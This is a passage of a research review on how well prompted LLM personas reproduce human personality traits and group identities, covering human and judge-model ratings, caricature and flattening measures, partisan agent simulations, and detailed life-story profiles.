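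The result for agreeableness comes almost entirely from the unkind chatbots. Chatbots prompted to be agreeable averaged 4.1, but the published averages imply that those prompted for some other trait scored about 4.0, so telling GPT-4o to be extremely kind made hardly any visible difference. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), which used judge models instead of people, also found that prompting for agreeableness or conscientiousness had less effect than prompting for openness or neuroticism.

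Users' ratings of conscientiousness also depended on the chatbot's job. They gave travel planners prompted to be conscientious 4.6 and those prompted to be careless 3.2, but in emotional support the careless chatbots scored slightly higher (3.97 against 3.93). A travel planner can show care with dates and bookings, while a chatbot offering emotional support has few chances to seem organised.

Self-reported traits were even worse predictors of how much users liked the conversation, with no correlation above 0.19 in any job. The traits that users perceived correlated with their experience ratings much more strongly, at 0.71 for agreeableness and 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. But the same users rated both the traits and the experience, and those who enjoyed the conversation may have rated the chatbot highly on everything. The travel figures suggest that this happened. Self-reported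 agreeableness correlated with perceived agreeableness at 0.60. If a kinder prompt improved the experience by making the chatbot seem kinder, self-reported agreeableness should correlate with experience at about 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.43. The actual correlation was 0.08, so the 0.71 is not a good estimate of the benefit of a kinder prompt.

### How much agreement to expect

People's descriptions of themselves don't match other people's descriptions of them very well either. Zou and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.36 across the Big Five, close to the average of 0.32 for their chatbots. As with the social media posts, though, the comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the prompts pushed each trait to an extreme.

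Agreement also varies across traits differently for chatbots than for people. According to research cited in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and their observers agree most about traits that are easy to observe and not strongly good or bad. The chatbots and their users agreed most about agreeableness, which is far from neutral. One possible reason is that an unkind person may not admit to it on a questionnaire, whereas a chatbot prompted to be unkind has a prompt that already describes it that way.

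Disagreement between raters limits any such correlation. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the self-reports and the human ratings, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

In the study of 25 models without personas, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, even though each model's score was based on a median of 37 ratings. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore have correlated with those ratings at no more than 0.55 to 0.78. Zou and colleagues had only one user per chatbot, so agreement between users cannot be calculated, and the true correlations are probably higher than the observed ones.

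But rater noise can't explain the small differences in the table. Each average comes from 50 users, so random errors mostly cancel out. Users were also willing to give extreme ratings, and gave the unkind chatbots an average of 1.7 for agreeableness. The high–low differences are better evidence than the correlations are that users barely perceived most of the prompted traits.

### Stories written by GPT-4 personas

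The chatbots' users all knew they were talking to a machine. An older experiment, *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether that knowledge matters. It was run by a different team from the one behind the P² prompts and used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt set all five traits in one plain sentence, for example "a character who is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". Each model had ten personas for each of the 32 trait combinations, or 320 in total. The personas' BFI scores differed strongly in the prompted directions on all five traits.

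Each persona then wrote an 800-word personal story, under instructions not to mention its traits. GPT-3.5 named them anyway in 97% of its stories, and GPT-4 did so in 32%. The researchers therefore gave readers only GPT-4 stories, one per combination, and excluded any that named a trait. Their filter checked for formal terms such as "introvert" and "conscientious", so it would have missed a line like "I wasn't exactly diligent when it came to planning", which appears in one of the published stories.

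Five readers rated each story on each trait from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it, and five others did so after learning that the author was an AI. The first two columns of figures show how strongly their ratings correlated with the personas' BFI scores. The last column shows how much the uninformed readers agreed with each other.

| Trait | Correlation, readers not told | Correlation, readers told | Agreement between readers |
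|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Openness | 0.22 | not significant | 0.04 |

Individual uninformed readers correctly judged extraversion as high or low in 68% of the stories and agreeableness in 51%, and their accuracy was close to 50% on the other traits. Taking the majority view of the five readers raised accuracy to 84% (27 of 32 stories) for extraversion and 69% (22 of 32) for agreeableness. Accuracy also improved for the other traits, so groups of readers could detect signs of these traits that individuals mostly missed.

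The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic from Cronbach's:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random, so an alpha of zero means that readers agreed no more than they would by chance. The value for extraversion looks too low. If each reader's rating correlates with the persona's score at 0.64 and readers make independent errors, two readers' ratings should correlate at about 0.64² = 0.41. The calculation may have treated a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, which would lower alpha. For the other traits, the same reasoning predicts only 0.05 to 0.11, so the near-zero agreement there is probably real. Readers mainly lacked evidence rather than ability, since the stories contained few signs of those traits that different people would interpret in the same way.

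Extraversion was the clearest trait in the stories, while agreeableness was the clearest in the chatbot conversations. A personal story places its narrator alone or among friends, which suggests how sociable the narrator is. A conversation about travel plans gives little evidence of how sociable the chatbot is, but the user notices at once if it is rude. A prompt that works for one kind of text therefore may not work for another.

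The correlation for extraversion was much weaker when readers knew that the author was a machine. The correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism fell slightly, and the one for agreeableness hardly changed. The informed readers also gave less varied ratings on four of the five traits, perhaps because they were reluctant to attribute a strong personality to a program. They found the stories less personal (3.99 out of 5, down from 4.32) but just as believable. The informed readers' results are the relevant ones for a chatbot that people know is a chatbot, and they are lower than the "up to 80%" accuracy in the paper's abstract suggests.

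### Recognisable traits and realistic ones

When readers correctly identify an introvert, they are recognizing signs in the text that they associate with introversion. These signs are usually easier to spot in a stereotype than in a real person. In one of the GPT-4 stories, the narrator sits in a library with a book called *The Art of Solitude* and feels annoyed when some teenagers laugh. Few readers would take this narrator for an extravert, but that doesn't mean introverts usually write about themselves this way.

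Recognition and realism need separate tests. Asking readers whether a writer is introverted tests recognition. To test realism, researchers could ask readers to tell an introverted persona's story from one by a real introvert, or measure whether the two kinds of writing differ from extraverts' writing by the same amount. The believability rating in *PersonaLLM* comes closest to testing realism, but readers rated whether the story, rather than the trait, was convincing and grounded in real life. One reader called a story believable but "somewhat exaggerated with the author's impulsiveness", which suggests doubt about the trait's realism.

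Real traits are hard to detect in text. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) had a language model talk with people and estimate their Big Five scores. The estimates correlated with the participants' inventory scores at 0.38 to 0.58, and the paper cites earlier studies with figures of 0.25 to 0.40. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the average is

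$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 62% to 70% for correlations of 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4, acting as a judge model in the *PersonaLLM* study, got extraversion right in 97% of the stories. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the personas were all extraverts or introverts with nobody in between. Still, a success rate of 97% is a reason to suspect exaggeration, even though a test of recognition counts it as an excellent result.

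Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also compared the stories with 2,467 essays by people who had rated their own traits. The essays showed 135 significant relationships between a trait and a type of word. GPT-4 reproduced 66 of them, and GPT-3.5 reproduced 42. The models' stories also showed relationships that the essays did not, such as more words about achievement from conscientious personas. The researchers suspect that models show an assigned trait strongly while real people are more mixed. The essays were streams of consciousness, not stories, so some of the differences may come from the type of writing.

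### When a judge model replaces the readers

Human ratings are expensive, and many researchers now use a judge model instead. The human part of the chatbot study cost $1,092, compared with $37 for the chatbots' questionnaires. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) goes further and proposes replacing self-reports with reports from several observer models, an approach based on informant reports in psychology.

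In some recent checks, judge models' ratings correlated strongly with people's. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and three human experts rated how strongly 200 responses expressed a trait, and the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.91. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared a judge model's ratings of how well a reply embodied its persona with those of three people, and reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with each person. On individual checklist items, that judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

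People and the judge agree more easily when the examples' scores are far apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) asked people to compare pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. *Steering at the Source* (2026) paired scores above 80 with scores between 10 and 30, using ten pairs per persona. These checks can catch a judge that is badly wrong, but they provide little evidence of whether it can tell a moderately anxious character from a very anxious one.

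*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with replies written to show a single trait. GPT-5.4 distinguished a trait from its opposite 97% of the time, but its strict accuracy fell to 44.6% when the alternatives involved a different trait, such as high extraversion in place of high agreeableness. Some of these errors may be understandable, since a reply can be both outgoing and kind. But a designer can't rely on a judge that confuses the two to check whether a prompt produced extraversion or just general pleasantness. Asking narrower questions about a reply's aims, its attitude to the other person and its style raised a Qwen2.5 model's strict accuracy on the hard test from 36.5% to 68.2%. The gain was smaller in comparisons of two replies at a time (from 72% to 81%), so part of the gain in strict accuracy may come from finer scores that produce fewer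 ties.

Judge models also have biases that people don't share, and averaging the ratings of several judges doesn't remove a bias they all have. GPT-4 gave the GPT-4 stories a perfect 5.00 for how personal they were, whether or not it had been told that an AI wrote them. It gave them 4.84 for likeability, while human readers who hadn't been told gave them 3.74. In the study of 25 models, the three judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

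Training a judge model on human ratings may help. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80% of their conversations and the users' ratings, then tested it on the rest. Its scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.77 for agreeableness and 0.52 for conscientiousness, well above the correlations for the chatbots' self-reports, but at only 0.28 for extraversion. Because each conversation had only one user, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the judge and how much from real differences between users. Those differences matter to designers. A judge model could give the same score to a tutor that half its pupils find warm and half find cold as to one that they all find lukewarm, but the two tutors need different fixes.

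## Stereotype and exaggeration in simulated people

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed one of the first measures of exaggeration, which is needed to tell a realistic persona from a caricature. They tested personas defined by race, gender, age or political views rather than by Big Five traits, as did most later researchers. Their results still matter for trait prompts, because "You are an extraverted person" leaves the model as much to fill in as "You are a conservative person" does.

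### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng and colleagues borrow their definition from writing about drawn caricatures. A caricaturist exaggerates the features that distinguish the subject from other people. Random distortions would not do, because nobody could tell whom the drawing shows. The method therefore checks first whether a persona's text differs from a default speaker's, and then whether it exaggerates what the model associates with the persona. It has three steps:

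1. Generate two sets of comparison texts. One prompt gives a topic and a neutral speaker ("A person posted the following comment on health to an online forum"). The other gives the persona and no topic ("A conservative person posted the following comment to an online forum").
2. Train a classifier to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the neutral speaker's. If its accuracy is near 50%, the persona made no detectable difference and cannot be a caricature.
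3. Find the words that best distinguish the two comparison sets, and use them to build a scale that runs from the topic to the persona. Then place the persona's comments on that scale.

The scale is a direction among embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cheng and colleagues average the embeddings of the persona's typical words and subtract the average for the topic's typical words. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and this direction, the exaggeration score is

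$$E=\frac{c_{\text{persona, topic}}-c_{\text{neutral, topic}}}{c_{\text{persona, no topic}}-c_{\text{neutral, topic}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic much as a neutral speaker does, and a score of 1 means that its comments express the persona as strongly as they do when the prompt gives no topic.

Here is an invented example with an introverted persona and made-up similarities:

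| Prompt | Comment | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on bicycle repair | "My chain kept slipping, so I replaced the cassette." | −0.30 |
| An introverted person, no topic | "I need quiet evenings alone to recharge." | 0.50 |
| An introverted person, on bicycle repair | "Fixing my bike alone is how I recharge, far from people." | 0.34 |

The score is (0.34 + 0.30) / (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.80, so the simulated introvert says little about bicycles. A comment such as "I fixed it at home because the shop was crowded", which still suggests an introvert but is about repairing a bicycle, might have a similarity of −0.14 and a score of 0.20.

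Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 in 2023, with 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the neutral speaker, but had the most trouble with "man" and "woman". In the forum comments, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people. In simulated interviews based on opinion-poll questions, an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. In comments about how to read guitar music, one nonbinary persona described "a really empowering journey" and the welcoming guitar community, while the man persona praised a guide for its clear steps.

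Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, led by health, then philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. Cheng and colleagues then made the health topic more specific in five stages, ending with questions such as how much social media harms your mental health. Exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific, probably because a vague topic leaves the model with little to write about except the persona. Testing a persona with "tell me about yourself" is therefore likely to show it at its most stereotyped.

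The score's main weakness is that it compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output. Real nonbinary people may mention gender more often than other forum users do, and without their comments we can't say how much is too much. The score shows that the persona is crowding out the topic, which is a good reason to suspect caricature, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's simulated nonbinary people mention gender more than real ones do.

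The method can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 was given no topic, its woman persona wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner, so "vacuum" and "cleaner" defined that persona's end of the scale. The words for the man persona included "laptop" and "battery". Even a very sexist comment about holidays would be far from both sets of words, so the low scores for men and women may partly result from the method.

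### Exaggerating a trait and erasing differences

A simulation can exaggerate the difference between two groups, or it can erase the differences within each one. Suppose that real introverts average 2.5 on a five-point scale of sociability and real extraverts average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone who guesses each person's group by whether the score is above or below 3 will be right with probability

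$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_E-\mu_I}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 73%. A model that moves the averages to 2 and 4 raises it to 89%, and this is exaggeration. A model that keeps the correct averages but halves the standard deviation also raises it to 89%, although its average introvert is exactly right. The problem there is that its introverts are too much like one another.

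Neither a recognition test nor the classifier in CoMPosT can distinguish an exaggerated average from too little variation among simulated people. The classifier's accuracy was above 95% for every persona in the interviews. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 giving less varied answers in the interviews than in the forum comments. The two faults also need different remedies. Toning down the adjectives in a prompt might correct an exaggerated average, but it would not make 100 simulated introverts differ from one another.

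*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) measured the loss of variation directly by comparing free-text answers from 3,200 people across 16 demographic groups with answers from matching personas in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each persona in each model. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers were less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from the two GPT models tended to fall into only three. For example, nonbinary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while nonbinary participants described a range of pronouns and of experiences with them.

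Making the output more random didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Differences *between* personas can disappear too. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls it persona collapse when a model given many different personas behaves much the same with all of them. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, report that more detailed personas can make this worse.

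### Descriptions written by outsiders

Wang and colleagues propose that models learn about groups largely from text written by outsiders. Writers rarely state their own race or eyesight when they discuss immigration, for example, so a phrase like "a person with impaired vision" appears mostly in text about such people, much of it written by others.

To test this, the researchers asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. They then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers the personas of four models resembled more. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, personas were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern held for people with impaired vision, nonbinary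 people, women and Generation Z, but mostly not for White people. It did not appear when personas judged whether a message was offensive. In an answer about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

This evidence is indirect because nobody counted who wrote what in the training data, but a second experiment supports it. Names accompany text that people write themselves, so giving a persona a name should bring its answers closer to the group's own. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually did this for Black personas, but not consistently for White ones.

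The same reasoning could apply to traits. Introverts write a great deal without calling themselves introverts, and the word is common in advice columns and personality quizzes. A prompt that contains it may produce the kind of introvert those sources describe, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Uniform answers from tuned models

Companies train chatbots to give helpful, inoffensive answers, and many researchers suspect that this training makes personas uniform. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares models before and after such training on questions from the World Values Survey. Answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the spread of human answers. In the Tulu 3 models, which other developers built on Llama 3.1, training on example answers reduced that ratio by 0.63 and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. The next stage, training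 on preferences between answers, is often blamed for bland chatbots, but here it increased the ratio by 0.05.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar drop without personas. Ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 3.6 for the tuned version. But the method grouped answers by shared wording, so some of the base model's variety may have been only in phrasing. The questions were also factual, and consistent answers to factual questions are usually desirable. *SimBench* (2025) found that when simulating populations, tuned models did better on questions where people mostly agree, and base models did better where people are divided.

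Tuning can't be the whole explanation. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also gave flat answers in Wang and colleagues' study, even though its developers had removed moralising examples from its training data. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested versions of two models with the safety training removed. The variance of the answers, as a share of the human variance, rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data lost variance too. If all you know about someone is their age and education, the best guess is close to the average for people like them, so a population made of best guesses will always vary too little.

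Tuning also affects which traits a model exaggerates. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that models toned down personas when the prompt called for maximum neuroticism or psychoticism (a trait that covers coldness and hostility). Similarly, users rated GPT-4o's chatbots as calm even when they were prompted to be "extremely" neurotic. So a simulated population may have both exaggerated kindness and muted anxiety.

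### A few cues take over

The remaining explanation is that a model builds the whole character from the most conspicuous facts in the prompt. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this against real behaviour, which CoMPosT had not done. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts as each of 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had discussed the 2024 US election. The prompt contained either a score for the user's political leaning or the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets.

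When models had only the score, most wrote replies that did not clearly follow the assigned leaning. When they had the tweets, they exaggerated it. The share of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users that supported the Republican side rose from 45% to 95%. For users whose tweets were neutral on balance, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Real users put emojis in about 13% of their tweets and hashtags in 4%, while about half of Mistral's replies included them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. About 5% of the real replies contained toxic language. Models rarely used it when they had only the score, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate once they had the tweets, as the 30 examples of the user's writing overrode any politeness learned in tuning.

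Nudo and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word gives extra weight to slogans and labels because these help predict the surrounding text, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for a reply "according to your profile" in at most 100 characters, which left little room for anything but the strongest cue. The effect also depended on the model. When given the tweets, the larger Gemini model matched the users' political output fairly well.

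### Partisan personas in a simulated network

A stronger test is to remove the suspected cues and see whether the exaggeration goes away. In October 2026, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos ran this test on a simulated social network in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. Earlier such simulations had tended to split into hostile camps, and the researchers wanted to know whether the split came from the interactions or was already in the personas.

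They built each persona from one respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. It listed demographic facts, interests, ideology ("You consider yourself slightly liberal") and the problems the respondent considered most important. It also contained three kinds of explicitly partisan statement, which the researchers removed one after another:

- loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump"
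- party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- the respondent's vote in 2020

In the main experiment, 500 agents used a Twitter-like platform for 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After reposting, it read the post author's short public biography and decided whether to follow them. The agents also answered a questionnaire before any interaction. The results below come from GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2 gave consistent results.

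| Statements removed | Gap in warmth towards own and other party | View of the other party's members | Ties across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points wider than in the survey | Uniformly hostile | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Also party identity | Narrower than in the survey | Less hostile | Large rise, near the real rate for Republicans |
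| Also the vote | Narrower still | Less hostile | Near the real rate for Democrats too |

With the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. The agents gave these descriptions before they had met anyone, so the platform can't have caused them.

Removing the partisan statements from only the public biographies hardly changed the network. Removing them from the private personas too reduced segregation from almost complete to a level close to that of US state legislators on Twitter, where 21.5% of ties cross party lines. So the agents' own instructions mattered much more than the labels they saw on others. Every condition kept the demographic facts, so they can't explain the change. The experiment therefore didn't test whether these facts have an effect, but Michailidis and colleagues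 cite earlier work in which political affiliation outweighed gender, age, race and religion in model-generated networks.

The researchers attribute the exaggeration to salience. A survey records where people stand on a question but not how much they care about it, and a persona turns each answer into an instruction that is always active. Some of the exaggeration starts when the prompt is written. The researchers wrote "You hate" for anyone who rated a politician or group at 10 or less out of 100, but a person who gives a rating of 8 may rarely think about the subject again.

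The researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political division did not change, which suggests that the personas were not extreme only because they contained too little else. As the researchers removed the political statements, division over soccer grew, but it never reached the level of the political split. This fits the salience account but doesn't prove it, because deleting a statement removes information as well as emphasis. A better test would keep the party statement and add that the person seldom thinks about politics.

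No version of the personas matched all the human figures. Once Democratic agents followed enough Republicans to match the human networks, their feelings about the parties were milder than those of survey respondents. A researcher who had stopped at the first version to match one figure would have had a network that looked realistic but was built from inaccurate personas. The human networks are also imperfect comparisons, since one consists of politicians and the other of people who followed politicians in 2012.

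Trait prompts seem vulnerable to the same problem, since an instruction like "You are extremely talkative" applies to every reply, while even a very extraverted person is sometimes quiet.

### Signalling a group without naming it

If explicit labels cause much of the stereotyping, a less direct prompt should reduce it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers and identifies three common ways of assigning a role: direct ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about its race and gender. It combines each with three ways of signalling the group: an ordinary description, a form-like one ("a person of gender 'female'") and a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

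Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers counted marked words, which were significantly more common for a group than for a White or male reference group. These included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, and "salsa" and "proud" for Hispanic men. The first column of figures gives the number of marked words that the published regression predicts for an average self-description with a direct role and an ordinary description. The other columns show how much a surname or an interview changes that number.

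| Model | Marked words | Change with surname | Change with interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | −18.9 | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 10 | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9 | −4.5 | −3.5 |

Surnames removed about half of the marked words in every model, and the interview removed between 38% and 50%. The form-like description helped less, and the third person made little difference. Surnames also made the texts within each group more varied in all five models, and the interview did so in three. Larger models did not always use fewer marked words, as the two models with the most were among the largest.

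A persona with fewer marked words is not necessarily more accurate. "Ms. Garcia" is a weaker signal than "a Hispanic woman", so the model may be simulating the group less. It may also misread the name. One model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A classifier could still identify the groups with over 90% accuracy, so the differences remained, though they were less blatant.

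Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, but they did have human answers to 100 opinion-poll questions. The interview brought four of the five models significantly closer to the distribution of these answers, but the gain was modest. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model, the average distance from people's answers fell from about 0.14 to 0.12, where random answers would score 0.25. Surnames helped only one model and made another slightly worse. Llama 3.3 70B often identified the majority opinion correctly, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, so its simulated groups had almost no disagreement. With the interview, Gemma also often dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant.

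Surnames don't signal introversion, so the closest equivalent for a trait is probably a biography whose facts imply it. That biography would need to include more about the person than the short ones in the validation studies did.

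## Whether richer descriptions of a person help

A longer biography should leave the model less to fill in than a short one, but researchers who have tried this disagree about the result. Bai and colleagues subtitled their paper "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need", whereas Bhattacharyya and Singla found that adding facts to personas made them more alike.

### From a questionnaire to a life story and back

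Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, tested how much of a real person's personality survives in a long prompt and in the text a model writes from it. They used data from 290 people who had answered a 60-item HEXACO inventory, along with questionnaires on trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits. Each person's data went through three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 received the person's 60 answers and other scores, some biographical facts and a short description of their appearance. It wrote a personality prompt of about 1,000 words that described every trait with examples of behaviour.
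2. GPT-4.1 played that person in a life story interview with 24 questions, adapted from one by the psychologist Dan McAdams. The interview covers the chapters of a life, its key scenes and the person's values, and the answers came to about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and scored the narrator on the 60 items.

The correlation between the final scores and the participants' own scores averaged 0.750 across the six traits. It was highest for extraversion (0.825) and lowest for conscientiousness (0.682). When a different group of people took a HEXACO inventory twice, 13 days apart, the median correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.887. Wigler and colleagues treat that figure as the human ceiling and describe their result as 85% of it.

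Calling retest reliability a "ceiling" is misleading here, because Claude Opus received the same answers that the researchers later used to check the result. A process that lost no information would have reached a correlation of 1. Retest reliability limits how well anyone can predict a person's answers on another day, since people's answers change. When Claude Sonnet scored the 1,000-word prompts directly, the correlation was 0.882, so most of the loss came from turning the prompts into stories. A correlation also doesn't measure error that shifts everyone's scores by the same amount. When the prompts were scored directly, participants' honesty scores were about half a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their self-ratings.

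Two checks suggest that the stories contain real information about personality. In a masked matching test, Gemini 3 Flash removed the biographical facts from the prompts, and other models chose which of five stripped prompts belonged to a given story. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were each right about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also searched 2.3 million words of stories and found no sentence that closely copied a questionnaire item. The result did not depend on GPT-4.1 either. When ten different models wrote the stories, the average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.74.

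The study does not show that the length of the prompt was responsible, because its only other condition had no personality information. It did not test a one-sentence prompt.

### Whether the traits are too easy to read

Models did all the writing and reading. In the *PersonaLLM* experiment, GPT-4 recognised extraversion in stories much more reliably than individual human readers did, so people might miss many of the signs that Claude Sonnet used.

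Models also recover traits less well from text by real people than from stories by simulated narrators. Wigler and colleagues cite correlations from earlier studies of 0.37 for interview answers, about 0.40 for life stories, 0.42 for stream-of-thought writing and 0.53 for other open-ended answers. If scores follow a normal distribution, a scorer would place a real writer on the correct side of the average 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 77% for the simulated narrators. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because a model wrote the simulated narrators' stories to express a personality, while natural text has many other influences. Some of the earlier studies also used older and smaller models as scorers.

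Even so, the gap suggests that the simulated people's traits may be exaggerated, as did GPT-4's success with the *PersonaLLM* stories. If the same scorer reached 0.75 on simulated stories but only 0.45 on real ones, traits would shape the simulated stories more than they shape real ones. This is an inference, because the 290 participants never told their life stories and the researchers could not compare real stories with the simulated ones.

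Some of the study's other results fit this inference. The researchers had models rate the prompts and the stories on features such as warmth and vulnerability, then measured how strongly each feature was related to each trait. In 54 of 90 cases the relationship was stronger in the story than in the prompt, which suggests that GPT-4.1 often added signs of a trait. The narrators also differed in content but hardly at all in style. Relative to its average, sentence length varied about 14 times as much between real speakers in conversation as between simulated narrators. Some of this difference may come from the setting, since a long interview about one's life tends to produce a more uniform style than a chat does.

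The simulated life stories can be compared with participants' behaviour in real conversations. For the 248 people with at least three recorded conversations, models rated both on the same ten features. The correlations between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.18, ranging from 0.08 for humour to 0.27 for vulnerability. The paper counts nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five meet its own threshold of 0.005, set to allow for ten tests. The prompts also included biographical facts taken from conversation transcripts, so some of the agreement may come from shared subject matter.

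People with high emotionality (roughly HEXACO's counterpart to neuroticism) varied more between positive and negative moods from one conversation to another, and their simulated stories varied more from one section to another. This is a more interesting form of realism than a high average score, although the correlation with emotionality was again stronger in the simulation (0.30) than in the conversations (0.17).

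Wigler and colleagues suggest that short prompts may have had little effect on behaviour in earlier research because they contained too little information. That may be true, but low correlations with three-minute conversations only weakly support it.

### Four simulated populations

Bai and colleagues compared populations instead of individuals. They created four sets of 600 personas, had DeepSeek V3 answer a 120-item inventory as each one, and compared how average trait scores changed with age in each set and in real people. The four sets differed as follows:

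- **Standard profiles.** DeepSeek received facts such as age, sex and occupation, sampled from 1994 US census data, and expanded them into a description.
- **Honest answers.** The profiles stayed the same, but a new instruction told the model not to appear "perfect, overly positive, or idealized" when it answered the inventory.
- **Narratives.** DeepSeek wrote each profile as a novelist would, in at least 2,000 words, and gave the character memories, fears and relationships.
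- **Fictional characters.** The profiles described characters invented by human authors and came from Wikidata, a public database.

The table shows how far each set's age curves were from the human ones, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Personas | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard profiles | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
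| Honest answers | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Narratives | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

Bai and colleagues call the falling totals a scaling law, meaning that scores get closer to the human distribution as profiles become more detailed and realistic. The improvement is large, but four points are too few to establish a law, and the amount of detail did not increase at every step. The "honest answers" set used the same profiles as the standard one. The narratives added detail, but they also replaced a neutral description with a novelist's, and novelists give their characters problems. Bai and colleagues also claim that the narratives corrected extraversion, but their table shows that it moved further from the human curve.

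The results for fictional characters are the hardest to interpret. These characters produced by far the best match, even though the casts of novels and films are not a representative sample of the public. Fiction contains plenty of selfish, careless and unhappy people, which may have offset the model's tendency to make everyone pleasant. DeepSeek may also have recognised some characters and drawn on what it had read about them as well as the profile. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

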